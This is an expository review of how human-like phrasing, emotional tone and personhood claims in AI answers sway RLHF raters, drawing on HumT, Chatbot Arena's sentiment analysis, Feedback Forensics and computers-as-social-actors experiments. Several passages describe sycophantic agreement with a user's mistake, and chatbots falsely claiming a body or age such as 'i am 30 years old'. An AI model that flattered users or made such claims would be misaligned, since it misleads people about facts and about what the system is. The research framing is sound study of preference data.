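# How Human-Like Presentation of AI Answers Affects the People Who Rate Them for Training

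## How human ratings train a model, and what makes an answer sound human

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Prediction alone does not produce a useful chatbot, so developers train the model further, partly on human judgements. A rater, who may be a paid annotator, a crowdworker or an ordinary user, reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one. The training then makes the model more likely to give answers like the preferred ones. The best-known version of this procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

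Developers want raters to pick the answer that serves the request better, but raters have only the text to judge from, and it conveys a manner as well as information. One answer may open with "Happy to help!" and sympathize with the user, while another gives the same facts flatly. Readers easily treat the first as if a person had written it. This is anthropomorphism, which means attributing human qualities to things that are not human. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, describe it as an automatic response that occurs even in people with advanced technical expertise. If it sways raters, their reactions to an answer's manner will be counted as judgements of its quality, and a model trained on their choices may come to sound more or less human for that reason alone.

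### From one choice to a trained model

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates style with two answers to a request from a user who is panicking about giving a presentation the next day. The first, blunt answer tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and "stop overthinking it". The second, warm answer begins "That sounds really stressful", calls the panic a normal reaction, and suggests one practice run, one or two points to get across, and then rest. If a rater prefers the warm answer, the request, both answers and the label "second answer preferred" form one preference pair.

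Developers collect many thousands of such pairs. To train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues first had contractors write example answers to about 13,000 prompts and trained the model to imitate them (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The contractors then ranked several machine-written answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs. When several raters judge the same answers, developers also have to combine their verdicts, for instance by majority rule. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) lists this step separately because it determines whether the data still show where raters disagreed.

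The pairs go to a second model, the reward model, which learns to give any answer a score. The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. *RENEW* (2026) has it in the form common in RLHF:

P(A beats B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the request, A and B are the two answers, and r(x, A) and r(x, B) are their scores as replies to x, which can be positive or negative. The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A lead of one point gives A a 73 per cent chance, and a lead of two points gives it an 88 per cent chance. Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 5 and 4 give the same probability as scores of 1 and 0.

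Training adjusts the reward model so that its predictions fit the labels. *HPS* (2025) describes this as a classification problem in which the penalty for each pair is −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)). The penalty is about 0.31 when the chosen answer scores one point higher than the rejected one, and about 1.31 when it scores one point lower, which leads to a larger adjustment. Some datasets also allow ties, which *RENEW* codes as 0.5, halfway between the other two labels.

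This penalty does not depend on the rater's reason for choosing an answer. The label on Lambert's pair would be the same whether the rater valued the advice to pick one or two points or liked the sympathetic opening. The reward model receives the whole text of each answer and learns to base its scores on whatever features help predict the winners. If answers with sympathetic openings win more often than their advice deserves, scoring those openings higher reduces the penalty, so the reward model will learn to do that.

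In the last stage, which involves no raters, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts without human labels for this stage, so a preference the reward model learned from one set of requests also affects answers to others.

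Direct preference optimization (DPO), an increasingly popular alternative, trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It raises the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

RLHF is only one part of current training. Lambert divides the training that follows initial text prediction into three parts: teaching the model to follow instructions, fine-tuning on preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. He describes preference fine-tuning as largely a matter of style and of subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Raters therefore have the most influence at the stage that sets how a model sounds.

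### Who does the rating

Some raters are paid annotators who follow written guidelines. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors based on a screening test. *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022) recounts that OpenAI found them through Upwork and Scale AI, onboarded them and wrote detailed instructions for each task. Such guidelines can tell raters how to handle an answer in which the AI claims to have feelings. They also tie the result to a small group. Ouyang and colleagues state that their procedure aligned the model with the preferences of their own labellers and researchers, not with any broader notion of human values.

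Crowdworkers do short tasks through an online platform, usually after reading about a page of instructions and with little contact with the developers. Users who vote on answers get even less guidance. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors compare answers from two models and choose a winner by whatever standard they like. Many chatbots instead have a thumbs-up button, which provides less information than a vote because the user rates one answer without comparing it with another. *HUMT DUMT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025), which introduces a score of human-like tone called HumT, uses Arena votes from about 14,000 internet addresses and PRISM, a dataset of ratings by some 1,500 participants across 75 countries.

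An effect found in one of these groups may not carry over to the next. A guideline may suppress a preference that voters act on freely, or create one that voters don't share. Coyne cites a large literature in which very small changes to a question's wording substantially change people's answers. He also distinguishes raters who stand in for the designers, raters who provide evidence about some fact, and raters who have authority as representatives of the public. Whether a preference for warmth counts as an error depends partly on which of these roles the raters have.

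### Three groups of cues

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes people's tendency to treat a system as if it had understanding or concern from anthropomorphic design, which is the deliberate use of cues such as names, emotional language and the word "I". Everyday talk about "human-like AI" confuses the two. Human-like presentation consists of cues in the text, whether a designer put them there or the model learned them in training. These cues can sway even a rater who knows that no person wrote the answer.

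Published taxonomies of such cues are long and use different headings. The most detailed is probably *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which lists 19 types of expression based on 395 outputs from 50 articles, posts and papers. Three broader groups are more useful for studying ratings.

The first group is human-like phrasing, which includes the first person, pleasantries, casual speech and questions back to the user. In *Mirages*, Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2023) treat much of this as register and style, and observe that pleasantries maintain social relations without conveying information. Pleasantries are therefore the easiest cues to add or remove without changing an answer's substance.

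The second is emotional tone, the enthusiasm, sympathy or cheerfulness that an answer expresses. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (Karami, Lutz and colleagues, 2026) lists 17 behaviours and gives emotional tone its own category, with "Glad you enjoyed it!" as one example. Warmth is the friendliness and care that a reader perceives, and it usually comes from emotional tone and phrasing together.

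The third group, claims of personhood, consists of statements in which a model presents itself as having feelings, a body, a life history, consciousness or the standing of a person. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user who gets anxious at parties asks how the chatbot copes, and it replies that it takes deep breaths and sometimes steps outside for a few minutes. The paper's scheme of 14 behaviours sorts such statements into claims of personhood, claims of embodiment and expressions of internal states, and has a separate fourth category for behaviour that builds a relationship with the user.

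The groups overlap, and one phrase can belong to all of them. *Dehumanizing Machines* (Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) points out that "I'm sorry" conveys emotion, empathy for the user and a sense of self at once. Ibrahim and colleagues count the word "I" towards personhood, but this section groups it with phrasing because a sentence like "I recommend restarting the router" doesn't attribute feelings or a history to the model. Denials are also hard to classify. DeVrio and colleagues note that "I'm just a language model!" may still make a model seem more like a person, because it suggests that the model can assess itself.

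Another difficulty is that "human-like" is a broad label. Karami and colleagues count the display of reasoning as a human-like behaviour, and their example is an answer that begins by saying that the best programming language for a career "depends". By that standard nearly every competent answer is human-like, and the label no longer helps to tell two answers apart. Ordinary readers also apply it broadly. In *Dehumanizing Machines*, 350 crowdworkers examined 700 model outputs, two people to each, and marked what seemed human-like to them. At least one of the two saw some human-like behaviour in about 80 per cent of the outputs: feelings or opinions in 46 per cent, social skills in 42, cognitive abilities in 40, a sense of self in 38 and physical actions in 18. Requiring only one reader out of two makes these figures high, but they still make it likely that both answers in an ordinary preference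 pair contain some human-like cues and differ in the amount and kind.

### One question, several answers

Abercrombie and colleagues open their paper with the question "Don't you love the feeling of sun on your skin?", a dialogue system's reply, and their own rewrite of that reply without the human-like features. In *HUMT DUMT*, Cheng and colleagues add two more answers, increasingly human-like in tone. The last row of the table is an invented example of an outright claim.

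| Answer | Phrasing | Emotional tone | Claim of personhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Generative language models do not have a physical form …" (rewritten by Abercrombie and colleagues) | Impersonal; third person throughout | None | Explicit denial |
| "As an AI language model, I don't have a physical form …" (the system's original reply) | "I", "my skin" | None of its own | Explicit denial, though "I understand" suggests a mind |
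| "Sorry, but I don't have a physical form …" (Cheng and colleagues) | "I", a conversational opening | Mild regret | Explicit denial |
| "I can imagine how uplifting and comforting that feeling must be!" (Cheng and colleagues) | "I", an exclamation, then a question to the user | Enthusiasm | Implied: the ability to imagine a bodily feeling |
| "Yes! I lay on the beach all Sunday." (invented) | "I", casual speech | Enthusiasm | Explicit: a body and a past |

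The first two answers contain nearly the same statements in the same order: a model has no body, it has no experiences or emotions, and many people enjoy the sun. They differ mainly in whether the model refers to itself as "I". The fourth answer leaves out the fact that the system cannot feel anything. A rater who prefers the fourth answer to the first may like its tone, or may not have wanted an explanation of language models.

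### When presentation has changed a judgement

Presentation has shifted a judgement when a rater's label changes while the substance of the answers stays the same. An experimenter can test for this in two ways. The first is to show raters two versions of one answer, with the same facts and advice but a different manner, and see whether one version wins more than half the time. The second is to pair an answer with a fixed rival, vary only the answer's manner, and see whether its share of wins changes. The second is closer to real rating work, where competing answers usually differ in content as well.

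In the Bradley–Terry formula, two versions of an answer with equal scores should split the votes evenly. If the versions differ only in manner and the warmer one wins 60 per cent of the time, its score is about 0.4 points higher (the natural logarithm of 60/40) because of its manner. One rater changing their mind proves little, since people do not always repeat their own choices. To show an effect of manner, the shift has to appear across many raters and requests, with the order of the answers mixed.

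Claims of personhood fit this test less well. Adding "I lay on the beach all Sunday" to an AI's answer changes its substance, because the statement is false. Even if everything else stays the same, raters who mark the answer down may be objecting to the falsehood rather than to the human manner.

Three other features tend to vary with human-like presentation. They are confounds, because any of them could explain a result attributed to human-like presentation.

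The first is length. Lambert's blunt answer has 24 words and his warm one has 48, and the longer answer also contains more specific advice. Lambert lists length bias among the known complications of RLHF, so raters could prefer the warm answer because it is longer. In the sunshine example, the impersonal answer is the longer one, with 58 words, while the enthusiastic answer has 15, including its closing question. An analysis that ignores length can therefore find a false preference for human-like answers in one dataset and miss a real one in another. *Dehumanizing Machines* used only outputs of between 50 and 500 characters, partly for this reason.

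Confidence is harder to separate from human-likeness because several taxonomies count hedging as a human-like cue. If a user asks for the capital of Malawi, a model can state that it is Lilongwe or reply "Maybe it's Lilongwe?" Cheng and colleagues class the second reply as more human-like in *HUMT DUMT*. Raters who prefer the first may want an answer that sounds certain rather than one that sounds impersonal. Designers face a dilemma, according to Abercrombie and colleagues, because people overestimate how factual a model's confident output is, but the hedges that would correct this make the system seem more like a person.

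The distortion probably runs in the opposite direction for flattery. *Not What, But How* (2026) includes "validation" among nine human-like cues and defines it as affirming, agreeing with or legitimizing the user's opinions, feelings and experiences. That definition covers comforting a grieving user, but it also covers sycophancy (agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy), such as endorsing a user's mistake. The overlap is common in practice. When Ibrahim and colleagues tested four models released in 2024, validation and first-person pronouns were the only two behaviours that appeared in more than half of every model's messages. One output in the collection by DeVrio and colleagues reads "Absolutely! You've hit the nail on the head." It is casual and enthusiastic, and it also tells the user that they are right. To find out whether a rater is rewarding the tone or the agreement, an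 experimenter needs a friendly answer that disagrees with the user and a flat one that agrees.

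## What existing preference data show about human-like answers

Several AI developers and research groups have published the ratings they collected, so researchers can look for an effect of human-like presentation without running an experiment. An analyst scores each answer for a feature of its presentation, then checks whether the preferred answers score higher or lower than the rejected ones. This method covers hundreds of thousands of judgements at little cost. Its weakness is that the answers in a pair usually come from different models, and they differ in content, length and accuracy as well as tone.

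Analyses of existing preference data conflict on whether people prefer human-like answers. In one large analysis, the preferred answers sounded slightly less human than the rejected ones. In another, voters favoured cheerful answers over neutral ones. Two others found that the link between tone and preference was weak or varied with the dataset.

### HumT: preferred answers sound slightly less human

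Cheng and colleagues based HumT on the observation that some texts are more likely to follow "she said" than "it said". They use GPT-2, an early and small language model, to estimate how probable a text s is together with each opening:

HumT(s) = log( [ P("he said" + s) + P("she said" + s) ] / P("it said" + s) )

The score is positive when the text fits a human speaker better. "Hello!" scores above zero and computer code scores below it. Cheng and colleagues average 100 computations of each probability to reduce noise. They score only the first 300 characters of each text, so an answer that opens with a friendly greeting counts as friendly even if two pages of dry instructions follow.

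HumT doesn't need a list of cues, so the features that drive its scores were identified afterwards, by comparing the highest-scoring quarter of texts with the lowest-scoring quarter. High-scoring texts contained more pronouns, especially "I", and more warm language. Low-scoring texts were longer and had more analytical language and longer words.

Four students checked the HumT score by labelling 60 model outputs and 60 web texts as more likely to come from a human-like or a non-human-like source. They agreed well with one another (Fleiss' kappa above 0.6, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), and the texts that most of them called human-like had significantly higher HumT scores. Texts written by people also scored higher than model answers to the same prompts. However, the students knew the project and worked on closely related research, and they judged texts one at a time.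 Their labels are stronger evidence that HumT can separate a greeting from a computer program than that it orders two similar answers to one question as an ordinary rater would.

Cheng and colleagues then applied HumT to five preference datasets, only three of which record what people thought of a model's answers. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose between answers from Anthropic's models. Chatbot Arena contains visitors' votes, and PRISM contains ratings from its international panel. In the other two datasets, either the judge or the writer was different. An AI model supplied the labels in UltraFeedback, and Stanford Human Preferences consists of Reddit votes on comments that people wrote.

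In all five datasets, the preferred answers had a lower average HumT score than the rejected answers to the same prompts. The gap is largest in PRISM, where the averages are 0.04 and 0.08. The paper's text assigns the higher figure to the preferred answers, but this is probably a mistake, because its conclusion that preferred answers are 4 per cent less human-like only follows if their average is 0.04. The score is a logarithm, so these averages mean that a human speaker was about 1.04 times as likely as a non-human one for the preferred answers, and about 1.08 times as likely for the rejected ones.

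This difference is small, and the gaps in the other four datasets are smaller. With so many answers, even a tiny gap is statistically significant. Cheng and colleagues consider the difference meaningful because it appears consistently even though quality, safety, clarity and many other factors also influence each label. But they compared averages and did not report how often the less human-like answer won, so their result cannot be converted into a win rate.

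Greetings may be an exception. In PRISM, preferred answers to greetings scored 3 per cent higher than rejected ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. On Chatbot Arena, Cheng and colleagues sorted the prompts into ten topics. Answers about life advice and creative writing sounded more human overall than answers about coding, but within each topic the preferred answers scored lower than the rejected ones, though the difference was not significant for mathematics. In PRISM, the preference for less human-like answers did not vary significantly with participants' race, gender, age or familiarity with language models.

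The same formula can measure other social impressions with different openings. For social closeness, Cheng and colleagues compared openings such as "my friend said" with "the stranger said". For warmth, they compared "friend", "lover", "mentor" and "idol" with "stranger", "enemy", "examiner" and "dictator". For femininity, they compared "she said" with "he said", and for status, verbs such as "commanded" with verbs such as "pleaded" and "asked". In model outputs, HumT correlated strongly with closeness (r = 0.87), moderately with femininity (r = 0.47) and warmth (r = 0.45), and negatively with status (r = −0.80). Preferred answers were accordingly more distant, higher in status, less feminine and less warm.

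Some of this correlation may come from the method, since all the scores use GPT-2 and the same 300 characters, but the differences between the correlations are still informative. HumT and the warmth score have a correlation of 0.45, so they share only about a fifth of their variation, and many answers with a high HumT score are not especially warm. HumT correlates much more strongly with low status. A hesitant or apologetic answer fits "he pleaded" better than "he commanded", and it probably also gets a high HumT score. In this analysis, raters who dislike hesitation could therefore look like raters who dislike human-like language.

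### Chatbot Arena: cheerful answers beat neutral ones

Chatbot Arena ranks models by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to its visitors' votes, with one strength score per model instead of one score per answer. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms for style:

P(A wins) = σ( β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + … )

Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models. Each z is the difference between the two answers in one style feature, such as length or the number of headings, and each γ is the weight of that feature. The regression estimates the strengths and the weights together from the votes.

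Li and colleagues divide the difference in length by the total length of both answers, because 20 extra tokens (word fragments) matter more in a short answer than in a long one. For answers of 600 and 300 tokens, the result is 300/900, or about 0.33. If the weight of length were 1.2 (an invented figure), the longer answer would gain 0.4 points and win about 60 per cent of votes between two equally strong models. Adjusting for length therefore lowers the strength score of a model that wins mainly by writing longer answers. In the actual votes, length had a larger effect than formatting. After adjustment for both, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

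In April 2025, Arena, the organization behind the site, extended the method to include the number of emojis and a label for tone, and called the new version Sentiment Control. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, assigned the chatbot's side of each conversation one of five tones: very positive (extremely enthusiastic or cheerful), positive (friendly and supportive), neutral (calm and factual), negative (mildly critical or dismissive), or very negative (angry or sarcastic). Arena instructed Gemini to ignore the user's messages and the mood of the subject. A kind answer about a funeral could therefore count as positive, so the label comes close to measuring emotional tone separately from content.

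Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time and negative ones 78 per cent of the time. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Very negative answers did surprisingly well, winning 54 per cent of the time against neutral answers and 65 per cent against negative ones. Arena attributes this to users who ask a chatbot to insult them for fun and then vote for the model that does so.

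In the regression, too, positive tone raised an answer's chance of winning, and neutral and negative tones lowered it. The effect of positive tone stayed strong when Arena removed the formatting features from the regression and left only tone and emojis. When Arena controlled for style, tone and emojis together, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

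The regression is stronger evidence than the win rates. A win rate of 64 per cent corresponds to a lead of about 0.58 points in the Bradley–Terry formula, but that lead reflects the whole answer, not just its positive tone. Very positive answers may be longer or come more often from strong models. The regression deals with part of this problem by giving each model its own strength score, so a model that is both cheerful and capable does not by itself make cheerfulness look effective.

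The regression cannot remove variation in answer quality within one model. An answer that begins "Good news, there's an easy fix!" is cheerful partly because the model has found a fix. When the same model fails to find one, its answer will probably be less cheerful and less useful. Arena acknowledges that positive tone and answer quality may be correlated in ways that the analysis does not capture.

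### Feedback Forensics: length and format matter more than tone

Both methods measure an answer's manner on one scale. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) instead tests 40 separate traits, including friendliness, politeness, enthusiasm, empathy, humour and casual language. For each pair of answers and each trait, an AI annotator (Gemini 2.5 Flash) selects the answer that shows the trait more, or marks the trait as not applicable. The paper then checks how often the rater preferred the answer the annotator selected.

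They summarize the result in a measure called strength:

strength = κ × relevance, where κ = (agreement − 0.5) / 0.5

Relevance is the share of all pairs in which the trait distinguishes the two answers. Agreement is the share of those pairs in which the rater preferred the answer with more of the trait. κ, a version of Cohen's kappa, rescales agreement so that 0 means chance, 1 means the rater always preferred that answer, and −1 means the rater never did. A trait therefore has high strength only if it often differs between answers and predicts the rater's choice when it does.

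Findeis and colleagues applied this to 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena, dating from June to August 2024. More structured formatting had the highest strength, 0.17, and was applicable in 7,082 pairs. Dividing 0.17 by 0.7082 gives a κ of about 0.24, so voters chose the more structured answer in about 62 per cent of those pairs. Greater verbosity came next (0.16), followed by factual correctness (0.11), more examples (0.10) and more confident statements (0.10). Strength was negative for concise answers (−0.09), an avoidant tone (−0.07), admitting limits or uncertainty (−0.05), refusing to answer (−0.05) and ending with a follow-up question (−0.03).

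Friendliness, enthusiasm, empathy, politeness and casual language are not among the five most favoured traits or the five most disfavoured ones, so their strengths on these votes must be between about −0.03 and 0.10. This is compatible with the clear advantage for cheerful answers in Sentiment Control, because a low strength can mean either that raters do not care about a trait or that they care about it but rarely see two answers that differ in it. For example, a win rate of 64 per cent corresponds to a κ of 0.28, but if the two answers differed that much in cheerfulness in only a fifth of all pairs, the strength would be just 0.06.

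In an extreme case, the trait "is more offensive" applied to only 70 of the 10,000 pairs and had a strength of 0.005. But in those 70 pairs κ was 0.74, meaning that voters chose the more offensive answer about 87 per cent of the time. This fits Arena's explanation that some visitors ask for insults and reward the model that delivers them.

Preferences over tone were clearer in two other datasets. In one of them, PRISM, which focuses on controversial and value-laden subjects, participants tended to prefer more polite and less casual language. Both politeness and casual speech can make an answer sound human, so a single score for human-likeness would mix these opposing preferences and could hide both.

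In the other dataset, MultiPref, two experts, two non-experts and an AI model (GPT-4 Turbo) judged each of the 10,000 pairs, so different kinds of rater can be compared. Findeis and colleagues split the human judgements into two expert sets and two non-expert sets. The table gives the strengths for the five traits on which the groups differed most.

| Trait | Experts (two sets) | Non-experts (two sets) | GPT-4 Turbo |
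|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More formal language | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.17 |
| More bold and italics | 0.16, 0.15 | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.21 |
| More concise | −0.26, −0.27 | −0.31, −0.32 | −0.32 |

All three groups preferred the same traits. For most traits, experts had the weakest preferences and the AI model had the strongest. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts and AI models may rely on simpler rules of thumb than experts do. Another possible reason for the AI model's stronger preferences is that it agrees with the trait labels because another AI model produced them. Formal language is the only tone trait in the table, so the groups differed by no more than about 0.06 on friendliness, enthusiasm or politeness.

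The preference for formal language fits the HumT result, since formal writing is more distant and less like speech. But it is only about a third as strong as the preference for verbosity, so length is a serious rival explanation for any apparent preference for a trait that varies with length.

### HH-RLHF: almost no correlation with sentiment or politeness

In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) looked for similar patterns in HH-RLHF, which has about 169,000 pairs of answers. Whether raters chose an answer had a correlation of about 0.017 with its sentiment score and about −0.007 with its politeness markers. The average sentiment of chosen answers was only about 0.03 standard deviations above that of rejected answers. Chosen answers also expressed joy and love slightly more often and anger slightly less often, but the two groups overlapped almost completely.

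These figures probably understate any effect of tone. Each HH-RLHF entry pairs a chosen and a rejected version of a whole conversation, and the two usually differ only in the last reply. Oprea and Bâra report average lengths of 956 and 940 characters and refusals in more than 70 per cent of both groups. These numbers are high for single replies, so they appear to have scored whole conversations. If so, most of the text they scored was identical in both versions, which would push any correlation towards zero.

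Opposite effects that cancel out could also produce a near-zero correlation. Many HH-RLHF prompts ask for something harmful or unsafe. In one example, a user says that they feel better when drunk. The chosen reply suggests breathing exercises and mindfulness, while the rejected reply begins "I'm glad that you're enjoying your alcohol intake." The rejected reply is more cheerful but gives worse advice. For a harmless request, such as a recipe, raters might well prefer a cheerful answer. Averaging over both kinds of request would then make cheerfulness seem not to matter.

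Other results from Oprea and Bâra confirm that weak overall correlations can mislead. Chosen answers were only 16 characters longer than rejected ones on average, yet giving a reward model each answer's length as an extra input raised its accuracy at picking the preferred answer from 72 to 75 per cent. They did not run this test for sentiment or politeness.

### Why the results disagree

#### The measures capture different things

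HumT and Arena's tone labels could produce opposite results from the same votes. Suppose a user asks how to save money. One model replies, "I'm sorry, but I'm not able to advise you on that. Could you tell me more about your situation?" Another replies, "Great question! Here are seven ways to cut your monthly spending," followed by the list. Most voters would choose the list. The refusal probably has the higher HumT score, because it consists entirely of first-person speech and a question to the user. Arena's classifier would probably label the refusal neutral and the list positive. A vote for the list would then count against human-like tone in the HumT analysis and in favour of emotional tone in Arena's.

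Findeis and colleagues found that Arena voters disfavoured refusals, avoidant answers and follow-up questions, which makes this scenario plausible. But the scenario does not entirely remove the conflict, because preferred answers also scored lower on Cheng and colleagues' measure of warmth, which should be closer to Arena's idea of a positive tone.

Automated measures can also disagree about a single trait. Findeis and colleagues compared answers from newer models with answers from GPT-4o, and had two AI annotators label the same pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated Gemini 2.5 Pro more polite than GPT-4o (strength 0.47), while Claude Haiku 4.5 rated it less polite (−0.22). For casual language in GPT-5.1-Chat, the two annotators' strengths were 0.03 and 0.63. These figures describe models, not raters' preferences, but they show how much a finding about politeness can depend on who or what applied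 the label. When two of the researchers labelled 101 pairs by hand, they agreed only slightly more often than chance on whether politeness distinguished the answers at all (κ = 0.09).

*Comparing Automatic Metrics with Human Perceptions*, a pilot study of three chatbots, found that participants' impressions of how human the chatbots seemed did not align well with an automated measure of anthropomorphism. Three chatbots are too few to estimate the size of the mismatch, but the result is a reason not to substitute a score computed from text for a reader's impression.

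#### Human-like answers often came from weaker models

Cheng and colleagues compared answers to the same prompts, but they did not adjust for which model wrote each answer. This matters most in the Chatbot Arena dataset, which dates from 2023 and contains answers from models of very uneven ability. In one of their examples, a visitor asked how to make some code asynchronous. Llama 13B opened with "No problem, I can help you with that!" and lost to Claude v1, which went straight to a list of methods. In another, a visitor asked a chatbot's age, and Dolly's reply, "i am 30 years old", lost to Koala's explanation that it was an AI. Both losing answers sound more human, but they are also less useful or false.

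The pattern had probably changed by 2025. Arena observed that newer models had become more emotionally expressive, and Grok-3, one of the models it singled out for emotional appeal, was among the strongest at the time. If weak models sounded the most human in 2023 and strong models sounded the most cheerful in 2025, raters who cared only about quality would seem to dislike human-like answers in the first dataset and like them in the second. Arena's regression gives every model its own strength score, so this explanation casts more doubt on the HumT result than on the regression result.

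Cheng and colleagues also describe a misleading cue in RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs for testing reward models. In one of its mathematics sets, the word "I" occurs in 94 per cent of the wrong solutions and almost none of the correct ones. Anyone who preferred correct solutions would therefore seem to dislike the first person. In RewardBench's ordinary chat section, by contrast, the better answers have significantly higher HumT scores.

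#### Length can explain part of the HumT result

Raters in MultiPref and on Chatbot Arena preferred longer answers, and texts with low HumT scores tend to be longer. Answers with low HumT scores would therefore win more often even if no rater cared about human-like tone. Cheng and colleagues did not adjust for length, so it may explain some of the 4 per cent gap in PRISM. Length is unlikely to explain the regression result in Sentiment Control in the same way, because the regression already includes it among the style features. The raw figure of 64 per cent is not adjusted for length.

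One could test this directly by adding HumT and the tone labels to Li and colleagues' regression, along with length and a strength score for each model. They designed the regression to accept any style feature that an analyst can extract. If the negative effect of HumT disappeared, the original finding would mostly reflect length and model quality. If it remained alongside a positive effect of cheerful tone, raters would like enthusiasm but dislike other human-like features, such as hedging or talk about oneself.

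#### Prompts and raters explain less

The subject of a request clearly has some effect on which answers people prefer. The gap in HumT scores between preferred and rejected answers was largest in PRISM, where people discussed contested questions, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that raters there particularly dislike a model stating its own opinions. People choose differently again when the request is a greeting or asks for insults. But the mix of topics cannot fully explain the disagreement. On Chatbot Arena, preferred answers had lower HumT scores in all ten topics, so a change in what visitors asked about between 2023 and 2025 would not be enough to turn a negative result into a positive one.

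Differences between raters are an even weaker explanation. The negative HumT result and the positive tone result both appear in votes from Chatbot Arena, so the same kind of rater produced both. In MultiPref, experts and non-experts had the same preferences but differed in how strongly they held them. Chatbot Arena's visitors may have changed over time or become used to friendlier chatbots, but none of these analyses tests either possibility.

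Differences in measurement and in the models being compared are the most convincing of the explanations considered here. The evidence that Chatbot Arena users mildly prefer cheerful answers to neutral ones is somewhat stronger than the evidence that people dislike a human-like tone, because the Arena analysis adjusts for answer length and model strength. However, that analysis covers only one site and one aspect of human-like presentation.

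### The limits of records of past ratings

All of these studies are observational. None assigned a friendly or neutral tone at random, so tone may vary with features the analysts did not measure. Adding variables to a regression controls only for features that someone has thought of and can score. Li and colleagues give the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and more accurate. They intended to follow up with randomized trials for this reason.

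The datasets also contain only answers that models produced. If nearly every answer is moderately friendly, the data provide little evidence about cold answers, even if raters would react to them strongly. Cheng and colleagues note, in discussing their warmth measure, that developers design chatbots to seem friendly and that openly cold or hostile answers are rare. Claims of personhood are even harder to study with these data, because neither HumT nor the tone labels distinguish "I'm happy to help" from a claim to have spent the weekend with family.

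A correlation can still affect training even if it has nothing to do with what raters wanted, because a reward model uses any feature that helps predict which answers they preferred. While developing DumT, a training method that uses HumT, Cheng and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3 for comparison on 500 pairs from PRISM, UltraFeedback and Chatbot Arena, chosen at random without using HumT. The model's answers had lower HumT scores after training than before, probably because the preferred answers in the data sounded less human than the rejected ones.

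## Experiments that change how an answer sounds

In an experiment, the researcher decides which answers sound friendly, confident or human. If the researcher also assigns the versions to participants at random, the skill of the model that wrote them cannot explain a difference in the ratings. But an instruction that changes an answer's tone often changes its content too, and many participants were students or ordinary users rather than annotators who follow guidelines.

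### Politeness towards computers

As early as the 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues ran experiments on whether people apply social rules to computers. Reeves and Nass (1996) illustrate one such rule with the example of an author who phones a reader to ask how good their book was. The reader will probably be polite and say it was fine, but may be less kind if somebody else phones.

Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), in *Are People Polite to Computers?*, tested whether people are polite when the author they are rating is a computer. Thirty Stanford undergraduates took a lesson on a desktop computer, which showed them 20 facts about American culture, gave them a 12-question test and told every student that eight of their answers were correct. After each question the computer also displayed praise for its own teaching, to make the polite response obvious. The students then rated the session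 on 21 items, such as how "helpful", "competent" and "friendly" it had been. Ten students did this on the same computer, ten on an identical computer in another room, and ten on paper.

Students who stayed at the same computer rated it 5.6 on the combined index, while those who moved to another computer rated the first one 4.5. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023), which later repeated the experiment, reports these figures. Ratings given on the same computer also varied less between students, with an average standard deviation of 2.0 compared with 2.5. Nass and colleagues took the smaller variation as a sign of white lies, because honest opinions tend to vary more.

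Reeves and Nass explained such results by evolution. For most of human history only living things behaved socially, so people respond automatically to anything that gives social signals, even if they know it has no feelings. This theory is called Computers Are Social Actors, or CASA. Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human computer interaction*, tested whether people are responding to the programmer rather than to the computer. All participants had the same interaction with a computer, but the researchers told some that they were dealing with the software's programmers. The two groups responded differently, which suggests that people ordinarily respond to the computer itself.

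The computer in the politeness experiment had no face or voice, called itself "this computer" rather than "I", and expressed no emotion. The kinder ratings therefore depended on which machine asked the questions, not on human-like wording. If the same effect exists for chatbots, it should be strongest when a chatbot asks for a thumbs-up in its own window. It should distort preference pairs less, because courtesy that raises both answers' scores equally doesn't change the gap between them.

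Flattery is a greater problem for preference pairs, since one answer may flatter the rater while the other does not. In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) tested whether flattery from a computer works like flattery from a person by giving 41 people one of three types of feedback during a cooperative task with a computer. *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions*, a later review that covers on-screen conversational characters, lists a preference for computers that flatter their users among the standard CASA findings. It also reports that people like a computer better when it praises other computers than when it praises itself.

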